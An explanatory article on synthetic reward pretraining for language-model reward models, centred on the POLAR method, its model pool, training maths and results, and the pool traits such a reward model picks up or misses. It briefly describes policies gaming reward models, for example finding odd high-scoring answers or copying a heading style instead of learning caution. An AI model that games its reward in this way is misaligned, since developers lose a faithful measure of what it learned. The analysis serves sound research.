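# How the model population used for synthetic reward pretraining shapes learned values

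## What is a reward model, and why pretrain one on other models' outputs?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including things the developers didn't intend to reward.

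Reward models have mostly learned from people, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Since 2025, some developers have trained the reward model on text generated by existing language models, without preference labels, before training it on human judgements. This earlier stage is synthetic reward pretraining, and the language models that supply the text are the pool. If the models in the pool share biases or blind spots, the reward model may learn them and pass them on to the models it helps to train, some of which could join the next pool.

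### Base models and chat models

A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of an online course on post-training, the model works in tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It generates a passage by repeating this step.

The model gets this ability from pretraining. Developers gather web pages, books and code, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next token well. Models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the same course. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and keeps generating text after that. Lambert calls this a "glorified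 autocomplete model". Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which Lambert covers in detail in *Lecture 2*. Developers collect prompts with good answers, put them in a chat format that marks who is speaking, and train the model to predict the answers. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, ten thousand examples were enough for a leading model, but about a million prompts is now typical. Strong language models now write most of these answers, so a chat model has usually learned from other models' writing before any reward model is used.

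The terms "policy" and "trajectory" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A base model and the chat model made from it are different policies because they assign different probabilities to the same answers. A trajectory is one complete text that a policy generates from a prompt. In a game such as chess, the rules supply the reward. No such rules exist for a request like "explain my test results kindly", so developers have to train a reward model, which learns from data how much reward to give an answer.

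### How a reward model learns its scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number at the last token of the answer. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer the annotator chose and one the annotator rejected.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

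P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If an annotator chose A, the Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about four and a half times as large.

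The loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given exactly the same loss. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and the model learns only from the kinds of difference that appear in the compared pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies reward models for images, concludes that the choice of training comparisons determines which reward the model learns. The formula also assumes that each answer has one fixed strength, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert describes it as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

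### What training on the scores does to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample several answers and keep the best-scoring one. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. Left unchecked, though, the policy tends to find odd answers that score well and read badly, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the policy they started with. Call the starting policy π₀ and the policy in training π. Training then seeks the π that maximises

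average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the answer minus the logarithm of π₀'s. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives. For a trajectory τ, the best policy π′ is

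π′(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) · exp(r(x, τ)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting policy gives A 80% and B 20%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 10, the penalty dominates and B rises only to 22%. With β = 1 it reaches 40%, and with β = 0.25 it reaches 93%. The smaller β is, the further the policy moves from its starting probabilities toward the highest-scoring answers. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

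Because the reward sits in an exponent, small biases in the scores can have large effects. If a reward model adds half a point to any answer with bullet points, then at β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer over an otherwise equal one by about 148. Real training runs only approximate this optimum. Lambert notes that 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, no longer use the penalty. One reason is that rewards that a program can check, such as a passing software test, are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores.

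### What "values" means here

Learned values are systematic preferences for some kinds of answer over others, seen in a reward model's scores or a policy's behaviour. If a reward model scores cautious medical advice above confident medical advice across hundreds of prompts, that preference is one of its values, as is a consistent bonus for long answers. A blind spot is a difference between answers that does not affect the score. Researchers can look for values directly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* describes earlier work that probed a reward model for bias by appending every word-piece in a model's vocabulary to a value-laden prompt.

 

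*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) defines reward models as networks that map text to scalar values, and "values" is used only in that sense here. It does not imply that a reward model wants anything, holds beliefs or has experiences, or that its scores match what people care about. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what goes into the single number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Lambert also cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same as a preference. For example, an annotator may click on answer B because they are tired or because its layout is nicer.

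### Why developers want to pretrain reward models

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and adds that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) treats this cost as the main bottleneck in training good reward models. Language models can supply labels for far less, but the labels then reflect a model's judgement instead of a person's. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost for ten public datasets with about 849,000 pairs in all. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, generating the answers would cost roughly $3,700 and labelling every pair would cost about $2,000.

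Scores also generalise poorly to new kinds of answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench, long the standard test, and on newer benchmarks. Raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably raise scores on the newer benchmarks. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained two types of reward model on the same labelled pairs: the usual type, which outputs a score, and a type that writes its verdict as text. The scoring model did better on new examples from the same dataset, while the text model did better on examples from elsewhere. They call the result preliminary, but it is consistent with the suspicion that scoring models overfit to the answers in their training pairs. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it moves the policy towards answers unlike those the annotators compared.

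Pretraining is an attempt to repeat what worked for language models: learn the general skill from plentiful cheap data, then use a small amount of expensive data to point it in the right direction. Developers have tried several raw materials:

- Outputs of a pool: in POLAR, the method of Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the reward model learns to tell whether two trajectories come from the same policy.
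- Pairs of generated responses: GRAM learns to write two answers to a prompt before it learns which of two answers people prefer.
- Web documents: Fan and colleagues train the reward model to score the true continuation of a passage above continuations of other passages.
- Forum votes: Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with the higher-voted answer as the preferred one.

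Only the pool outputs and the generated pairs make the pretraining synthetic in the sense used here, because forum votes are human judgements and web documents are mostly human writing.

### Five routes from existing models into a reward model

The pretraining pool is one of several ways existing language models can influence a reward model or the rewards it gives.

1. Starting weights. A reward model normally begins as a copy of a language model and can keep some of that model's tendencies. Dou and colleagues started POLAR from InternLM2.5, a Chinese open model. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.
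2. Pretraining pool. The models that generate the pretraining text determine which differences between answers the reward model gets to learn from.
3. Candidate answers. Annotators can choose only among the answers in front of them, and language models usually write those. The clearest numbers come from video. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that in preference benchmarks the identity of the two video generators alone predicts 74% to 78% of the labels. A reward model can therefore get most labels right by recognising the generator. One that had trained on human preferences rated two unfamiliar generators below their human win rates, and two familiar ones above.
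4. Model labels. A language model may do the choosing. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people labelled a small set of pairs, language models labelled more with those as examples, and a later stage filtered and labelled tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation.
5. References. A reference is an example answer against which POLAR compares a candidate answer. Dou and colleagues use references throughout reinforcement learning, and their method allows strong language models to write references as well as people. A reference leaves the reward model's weights alone but changes the score that a given answer receives.

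A model family, such as Qwen or Llama, is a set of models from one developer that share data, architecture or weights. One family can enter by all five routes at once, which makes it hard to tell which route caused an effect. If POLAR favoured a certain style of answer, the style might come from the pool, from InternLM2.5 or from the references. To show that it came from the pool, an experiment would have to change the pool, hold the other four routes fixed and measure the resulting values. No one appears to have published such an experiment, so the argument that the pool influences values has to rely on how the training works and on evidence about the other routes.

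## How does POLAR turn a pool of language models into a reward?

POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning, is the best-documented case of synthetic reward pretraining. Dou and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University used it to build two reward models, POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B, which have 1.8 billion and 7 billion weights.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR takes two answers to a prompt, a reference and a candidate, and gives the pair a single score. Pretraining raises the score when the same policy wrote both texts and lowers it when different policies did. Fine-tuning on human rankings then shifts the score's meaning from "written by the same model" towards "about as good as the reference". In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reference for each prompt, and the policy earns more reward the closer its answer is to that reference.

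The idea starts from the formula for the best policy, π′ = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, τ) = β · log(π′(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out of comparisons and leaves a ratio between two policies, the one where training starts and the one where it would end. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model is a tool for telling policies apart, and they train it as one. The formula motivates this objective but doesn't prove that it works, because the formula requires the probability that each policy gives to a particular answer, and POLAR gets only a sampled text from each policy.

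### Making the pretraining data

Each training example takes four steps:

1. Take a document from the kind of corpus that developers pretrain language models on, and keep only its opening, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long. This prefix is the prompt.
2. Draw two different policies at random from the pool.
3. Have the first policy continue the prefix twice and the second policy continue it once, up to 4,096 tokens each time.
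4. Use one of the first policy's continuations as the reference. Its other continuation is the positive candidate, and the second policy's continuation is the negative one.

Call the prefix p, the first policy's texts A₁ and A₂, and the second policy's text B₁. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with authorship in place of an annotator's choice. Suppose the prefix is the opening of a lentil soup recipe, which Qwen2.5-7B continues twice and Gemma-2B once. If the reward model scores the Qwen pair at −1 and the mixed pair at −3, the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13. The loss would be the same even if Gemma's recipe were better, or the only one safe to eat. The labels require no annotators because the developers already know which model wrote each continuation.

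The sampling settings affect how much of each model's distinctive behavior gets into the data. Dou and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures left too little contrast between policies to learn from, and higher ones distorted the policies. Dou and colleagues also limited sampling at each step to the 50 most likely tokens (top-k = 50) and, among those, to the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability (top-p = 0.9). These cutoffs remove rare continuations, so the reward model trains on a somewhat narrower range of text than the pool could produce.

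Some models got stuck repeating the same passage. Dou and colleagues shortened the repeats but deliberately kept signs of the repetition. That makes sense for this objective, since repetition is good evidence of which model wrote a text.

A small part of the data uses human instructions as prompts instead of prefixes, with chat models writing the answers.

### Who is in the pool

The pool has 184 policies: 53 open base models, 53 open chat models, and 78 checkpoints of a single base model, InternLM3-8B-base. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through its training. Sorting the published list by family gives these counts:

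| Family | Developer | Base models | Checkpoints | Chat models | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 10 | 78 | 12 | 100 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22 | 0 | 22 | 44 |
| Yi | 01.AI | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Llama | Meta | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| GLM | Zhipu AI | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma | Google | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All | | 53 | 78 | 53 | 184 |

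More than half of the policies come from the laboratory that built POLAR, and POLAR's starting weights come from the same family. Two American developers account for 15 policies. The pool has no closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Dou and colleagues say they picked models for their differing pretraining data and varied responses, and added the checkpoints to broaden the pool. Checkpoints of one model are closely related, so the pool has fewer than 184 independent sources. The published figures don't give the number of tokens each model wrote, so each developer's share of the text is uncertain.

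Base models and checkpoints wrote 3.56 trillion of the 3.60 trillion tokens in POLAR's pretraining text, and chat models wrote 0.04 trillion, or about 1%. Nearly everything POLAR learned in pretraining therefore came from models continuing documents. Refusals, warnings and other typical chat-assistant behavior can have played only a small part.

POLAR-7B trained once on all 3.6 trillion tokens, close to the 4 trillion that Dou and colleagues report for pretraining the language model it started from. Training took 175 hours on 912 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 160,000 chip-hours. POLAR-1.8B trained on 0.94 trillion tokens using about 18,000 chip-hours. Neither chip-hour figure appears to include generating the text. Dou and colleagues expect that step to make data for POLAR considerably more expensive than ordinary pretraining data.

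### Fine-tuning on human rankings

After pretraining, the score reflects authorship and nothing else. Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 150,000 examples, each with a prompt and three answers that company staff had ranked from best to worst. The best answer becomes the reference, and the loss keeps its form:

loss = −log σ(r(p, best, second) − r(p, best, third)).

Training on a human ranking thus assumes that the second-best answer is closer to the best than the worst one is. That is often reasonable, but a ranking doesn't guarantee it. For example, the best and worst answers could both be long and detailed, with one dangerous error in the worst. A short, safe answer in second place may then resemble the best answer less than the worst one does.

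The paper gives two accounts of where the three answers came from. In the main text (section 3.4), one policy generates all three, and the human ranking is used to treat them as if they came from different policies. In the appendix (D.2), most prompts come from existing preference datasets that already include two answers, and a third comes from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. For the smaller set of real user queries, the answers come from models in the pool or from the same four models.

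The difference matters for learned values. If one policy wrote all three answers, the annotators' ranking can't depend on which model wrote which. If several models wrote them and annotators tended to favour GPT-4o's, the reward model could lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o's style, a skill it has just been trained in on trillions of tokens. The appendix is more specific and probably describes what happened, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two descriptions.

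Dou and colleagues also present POLAR's small number of labels as an advantage, but here too their figures conflict. They list about 40 million labelled samples for a rival, Skywork-Reward-8B, in their comparison of resources, but 80,000 pairs in their description of the model. If the 80,000 figure is right, POLAR used nearly twice as many labelled examples as Skywork-Reward-8B.

### Using POLAR in reinforcement learning

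For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues gathered 1.25 million prompts that didn't overlap with the fine-tuning prompts. For each prompt, they randomly chose one of the same four models (OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, or DeepSeek's R1 or V3) to write a reference answer, with no human annotators involved. In the usual training loop, POLAR then scored each of the policy's answers against its reference, and a standard algorithm called PPO updated the policy.

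So the reward is POLAR's measure of how close a response is to what one of four leading models of early 2025 wrote. None of the four is in the pool, so a habit they share, such as ending medical answers by recommending a doctor, could earn reward even if no model in the pool had it.

In their NeurIPS slides for *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that the method "Decouples optimization objectives from subjective preferences". This fairly describes the pretraining labels, which involve no judgement of quality, but not the finished reward, which depends on human rankings and on the four models' answers. In the paper, they fault methods that use a language model as a judge for carrying over the judge's biases, but model-written references let in the same kind of bias at a different point.

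### The strawberry scores

Dou and colleagues publish POLAR-7B's scores for answers to "How many r's are there in 'strawberry'?", a question that language models used to get wrong. The reference is one sentence giving the correct answer, 3.

| Candidate answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct, slightly reworded | −1.34 |
| Correct, after spelling out the letters and counting 3 | −6.48 |
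| Correct, after spelling out the letters and counting 2 | −9.29 |
| Wrong, otherwise worded like the reference | −9.52 |
| Wrong, after spelling out the letters and counting 3 | −9.56 |
| Wrong, slightly reworded | −9.93 |
| Wrong, after spelling out the letters and counting 2 | −10.94 |

The order is sensible, since all the correct answers score above all the wrong ones, and faulty reasoning lowers the score even when the final number is right. The gaps are less reassuring. A correct answer that spells out the letters first scores 7.2 points below a copy of the reference, and a wrong number in the reference's own wording scores only 3.0 points below that correct answer. Reinforcement learning would therefore strongly reward a policy for matching the form of the reference as well as its content.

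The official code repository, InternLM's *POLAR*, lists a similar set of scores with a longer reference that spells out the letters. The plain correct sentence that scored 0.69 when it was its own reference now scores −6.71, while a correct answer that counts the letters scores −2.01. Changing the reference reversed the order of the two styles, so POLAR has no fixed preference here for brief or worked answers. This makes its learned values harder to measure, because a preference found with one set of references may disappear with another.

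A second example shows that the score depends on more than the number of shared words. The prompt asks for one short, witty sentence summarising the first book of the science-fiction novel *Dune*. One candidate copies most of the reference but replaces its spice and sandworms with magic and wizards, and it scores −7.71. A quite different joke with the right facts scores higher, at −6.92. The gap is under a point, however, and a single chosen example can't show how often this happens. Human preference tests give broader evidence. OpenAI's text-embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so a program can compute how similar two texts are. Choosing the answer more similar to the reference by this measure was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for POLAR-1.8B.

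### How well it works

The preference tests used RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions with ranked answers, and a second set built from real user queries. The reward model received the top-ranked answer as its reference and had to score the second-ranked answer above the third, which random guessing would get right half the time.

In their abstract, Dou and colleagues highlight science and technology questions, where POLAR-7B scored 81.0% against 54.8% for the best competitor, and creative writing, where it scored 85.5% against 57.9%. The lead is much smaller across all categories, where POLAR-7B averaged 76.3% and Skywork-Reward-27B averaged 72.4% without using the references. The competitors were at some disadvantage because they had never trained with references. When Dou and colleagues added the reference to the competitors' prompts, scores usually fell, though one competitor rose to 60.7%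 on the science questions.

The reinforcement learning results are stronger. Dou and colleagues trained four chat models with each reward model and tested them on 20 benchmarks covering conversation, following instructions, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. WorldPM, the reward model pretrained on forum votes, was the best competitor every time.

| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM (72B) | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
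| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

Unlike WorldPM, POLAR had the advantage of references from stronger models, but imitating those references doesn't by itself explain the policies' gains. Dou and colleagues tested this by training three of the policies directly on the same prompts and references, with no reward model. InternLM3-8B ended at 56.44 and Qwen2.5-7B at 54.66, both slightly below where they started. Qwen2.5-32B rose to 65.82, still well short of the 70.47 it reached with POLAR-7B.

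### What the pool contributed

To see how much of this comes from the pool, Dou and colleagues removed parts of the method. One variant skipped the pretraining and used only human rankings, with references. Another also dropped the references, which makes it an ordinary reward model. A third, tested only at the smaller size, kept the pretraining but used no human rankings. The benchmark averages below are for InternLM3-8B, which started at 56.49.

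| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Benchmark average, 1.8B | Benchmark average, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rankings only, no references | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings only, with references | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Pretraining only, with references | 66.3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Full POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |

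Pretraining made almost no difference to preference accuracy, adding 1.4 points at the smaller size and subtracting 0.2 at the larger. References added 9.3 and 5.7 points. Most of the large gain on science questions also came from references. The 7B model without pretraining already scored 77.4% there, compared with 54.8% for the version without references.

Pretraining added 3.2 points to the benchmark average in reinforcement learning at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger. With the 7B reward model, nearly all of the gain came from general conversation, which rose from 31.1 to 37.4, and instruction following, which rose from 68.3 to 73.3. No other category gained more than 1.4 points.

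Pretraining improved the trained policy without making the reward model better at predicting human preferences. Dou and colleagues suggest this is because preference tests miss much of what a reward model needs. A reward model pretrained on trillions of tokens from many models may cope better with the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces. The gains may also come from how the answers are judged. The conversation benchmarks with the largest gains, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, use a strong language model as the judge. If pretraining made POLAR better at pulling the policy towards GPT-4o's style, and the judge gives that style higher scores, results would improve for that reason alone. The published experiments can't separate the two explanations.

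The variant without human rankings comes closest to showing what POLAR learns from the pool alone. It scored 66.3%, well above guessing and about the same as InternLM2-Reward-20B (66.7%), which trained on more than 2.4 million preference examples. Dou and colleagues are too harsh when they write that this variant "fails to achieve meaningful performance". But the embedding model, which has no information about policies, scored 65.5% on the same test, so much of the variant's score may come simply from similarity to a good reference. Some category scores rest on very few questions. The variant scored 92.3% on reasoning, far above full POLAR's 69.2%, but those figures match 12 and 9 correct answers out of 13.

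Harmlessness is the category closest to what people usually mean by values. With pretraining alone, accuracy was 65.7%, no better than the embedding model's 66.1%. Full POLAR-1.8B reached 74.2%, but the version with human rankings and no pretraining reached 73.9%. At the larger size, that version scored 78.4%, slightly ahead of full POLAR's 77.7%. On this test, the ability to pick the less harmful answer came from the human rankings, and the pool added nothing measurable. This is some evidence against a strong influence of the pool on values, but it is limited because the test supplied an answer that people had already ranked best, and recognising what resembles a harmless answer is easier than preferring harmlessness unprompted.

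### The scaling law

Dou and colleagues also trained five smaller reward models, with 50 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the loss on held-out examples and found that it falls smoothly with the number of weights N and with the computing power C:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342).

Both curves fit closely, with R² values of about 0.99. The exponents are small, so ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 9%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 8%. If N counts individual weights, the first formula gives a loss of 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Even the largest of the five models could not reliably identify which two texts came from the same language model.

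This loss measures how well the reward model recognises policies, and a model that does this well needn't agree with people. POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B performed similarly on the preference tests, but the larger one usually trained better policies. A larger reward model might also learn subtler habits of the models in the pool, desirable or not.

Dou and colleagues didn't vary the pool in any of these experiments, for example by dropping the 78 checkpoints, evening out the model families or raising the share of chat models. They also didn't measure values beyond the harmlessness category, such as political or moral leanings, or test how readily a policy flatters users or whether its answers became more alike. A first experiment could compare several pools using runs as small as those for the scaling law, which used at most 1.5% of POLAR-7B's tokens. Researchers can also examine the existing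 model as it was before training on human rankings, because *POLAR-7B-Base*, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, is free to download.

### Later uses

Later projects have mostly used the finished POLAR-7B and changed the policy or the references. In the repository, InternLM reports training Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, on a public dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The gains follow the earlier pattern. Scores rose from 58.4 to 72.1 on WildBench and from 87.2 to 95.4 on AlpacaEval, but only from 67.5 to 68.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. The one large gain outside conversation was on a test of basic Python programming, where the score rose from 83.7 to 93.0.

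Shanghai AI Laboratory also used POLAR-7B to train Intern-S1, its 2025 model for scientific work with text and images. Reinforcement learning covered more than 1,000 tasks, and programs or a separate checking model could verify the answers to many of them. POLAR supplied the main reward for open-ended conversation, where answers can't be verified this way. Each reference came from a leading model chosen at random from a set of open and closed models, and POLAR scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Intern-S1 started from Qwen3, so its reward model was built on a different model family, and the references came from several others.

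*GRAM-R²* (2025) groups POLAR with GRAM as reward models pretrained on unlabelled data. It also uses unlabelled data, but to train a reward model that reasons before giving a verdict. No successor seems to have retrained POLAR on a different pool.

The most informative later use replaces the model-written references with human ones. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained one agent to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies. For the reviewing agent, each reference was a real review from a conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR. The reward had four parts, and POLAR's was

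2 · tanh(score / 10),

which keeps it between −2 and 2 however extreme the raw score. The other three rewarded the right format, sensible use of a search tool, and citations that matched papers the agent had actually found.

On held-out papers, the reviewing agent's average POLAR score rose from −2.36 to −0.91, while GPT-5.2 scored −2.05. The agent should do well on this measure because it was trained on it. On a separate measure of similarity to the human reviews, the agent improved from 0.79 to 0.90, but GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 0.95. Under the reward formula, the rise in the POLAR score adds roughly 0.3 points, while better citations add about 3.4. POLAR was therefore a minor source of the improvement, and it rewarded similarity to human reviewers, including any biases they had.

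## Which traits of the pool does this training pick up, and which does it miss?

POLAR's pretraining picks up traits on which the models in the pool differ and misses traits they share. A trait is anything an answer can show or lack, such as bullet points, an apology or a refusal. If half the models use bullet points often and the other half rarely do, bullet points help identify which model wrote a text, so the reward model learns to respond to them. If every model recommends seeing a doctor equally often, that recommendation doesn't help identify the writer, so this training does not push the reward model to respond to it.

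The calculation below shows which score minimises Dou and colleagues' pretraining loss. It doesn't come from their paper or from any experiment, and it describes an ideally trained reward model at the end of pretraining, before any human rankings are used.

### The score that minimises the loss

Take a prompt p and a reference a, and suppose the developers draw each of the N policies in the pool equally often.

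1. The reference is evidence about its author. By Bayes' rule, the chance that policy i wrote it is wᵢ = πᵢ(a | p) / Σⱼ πⱼ(a | p).
2. The matching candidate comes from the same author. Its probability of being some text c is therefore S(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · πᵢ(c | p), an average over the pool that favours the likely authors of the reference.
3. The mismatched candidate comes from another policy. In a large pool, its probability of being c is close to the plain average over all policies, M(c).
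4. Given two candidates c and d, one of each kind, the odds that c is the match are S(c) · M(d) to S(d) · M(c).
5. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of those odds.

The best score is therefore

r(p, a, c) = log( S(c) / M(c) ) + a constant.

A candidate scores highly if the models most likely to have written the reference would write it more often than the pool as a whole would. Being common in the pool doesn't raise a candidate's score, because it increases both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction.

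The same reasoning applies to contrastive learning, a wider family of methods that train a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The usual loss, InfoNCE, compares one match with several mismatches. With a single mismatch, the InfoNCE formula in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) has the same form as POLAR's loss. Research on what contrastive learning overlooks, most of it on images, is therefore relevant to POLAR.

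The result also resembles the formula that motivated POLAR, in which the ideal reward is β · log(π′/π₀), where π′ is the target policy and π₀ is the starting policy. POLAR's pretrained score replaces the target policy with the models likely to have written the reference, and the starting policy with the pool average, so the score depends on which models are in the pool.

### A worked example

Suppose half the models show a trait in 90% of their answers and the other half show it in 10%. If the reference shows the trait, there is a 90% chance that it came from the first half. The matching candidate then shows the trait with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, against 0.50 for the pool average. A candidate with the trait scores log(0.82/0.50) = 0.49, and one without it scores log(0.18/0.50) = −1.02. The difference is 1.52, which corresponds to an 82% chance that the candidate with the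 trait is the match.

The table gives the lead of a candidate that agrees with the reference on the trait over one that doesn't. This lead shrinks quickly as the two halves become more alike. The last column shows how much the average loss falls when the reward model learns a trait that is the only clue to authorship.

| Rate in one half of the pool | Rate in the other half | Lead if the reference shows the trait | Lead if the reference lacks it | Fall in average loss |
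| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first and third rows, at least some models show the trait 90% of the time, yet it matters a great deal in one and not at all in the other. In general, if m is the trait's average rate and v is the variance of that rate between models, the lead when the reference shows the trait is

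log(1 + v/m²) − log(1 − v/(m(1 − m))),

which is zero whenever v is zero.

Training can pick up a trait even if few models in the pool usually show it. If only the pool's 11 Llama models showed a trait 90% of the time and the other 173 showed it 10% of the time, a reference with the trait would still give a matching candidate a lead of 1.31. But only about 15% of references would have the trait, so the reward model would have fewer chances to learn it.

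### Shared biases become blind spots

Suppose every model in the pool ends 90% of its medical answers by recommending a doctor. A developer thinks this is excessive and supplies human-written references that usually leave out the recommendation. The third row applies, so the pretrained score gives no advantage to answers with or without it.

The policy in training probably has the habit too, since it resembles the models in the pool. Under the formula for the best policy, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, so a policy that starts out making the recommendation 90% of the time will still do so after training. To bring that down to 10%, the reward for answers without the recommendation would have to be 4.4β higher. The bias therefore passes to the new model even though the reward model doesn't favour it. A developer who checked the reward model for a preference would find none,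 because the problem is that the reward model doesn't penalise the habit.

The derivation gives no score for behaviour that no model in the pool shows, because S and M are both zero and their ratio is undefined. Any score fits the training data equally well, so the score depends on how the network generalises from other texts. This would apply to a human reference that argues in a way no language model does. It would also apply to very rare behaviour, because POLAR's sampling cutoffs removed the least likely continuations.

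### Family marks can crowd out values

Models in one family probably share many small habits. A habit is a strong clue to authorship if nearly all models in the family have it and few outside it do. Formatting is a likely example, though Dou and colleagues didn't test which clues POLAR uses.

A strong mark can make other differences almost worthless to the score. Take two equal halves of a pool again. The first uses a certain heading style in 99% of answers and gives cautious advice in 90%. The second does so in 1% and 10%. Within each half, the two traits occur independently. If the reference shows both, the best scores are:

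| Candidate | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Heading style and cautious advice | 0.69 |
| Heading style only | 0.61 |
| Cautious advice only | −1.78 |
| Neither | −5.41 |

Caution adds 3.6 points without the headings but less than 0.1 with them, because the heading style already shows who wrote the response. A policy in reinforcement learning could get nearly the whole reward by copying the headings, which is presumably easier than learning when to be cautious. This happens even with a perfectly trained reward model and a pool whose halves do differ in caution.

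POLAR has some protection against this, because policies from the same family share that family's marks. Of the 131 base models and checkpoints that generated nearly all the pretraining text, 88 are InternLM models. If Dou and colleagues drew each policy equally often, about 48% of comparisons were between two members of the same family, and 35% were between two checkpoints of the same InternLM3 model. In those cases the reward model has to distinguish the policies by something other than a family mark, such as a difference in skill or a tendency to repeat.

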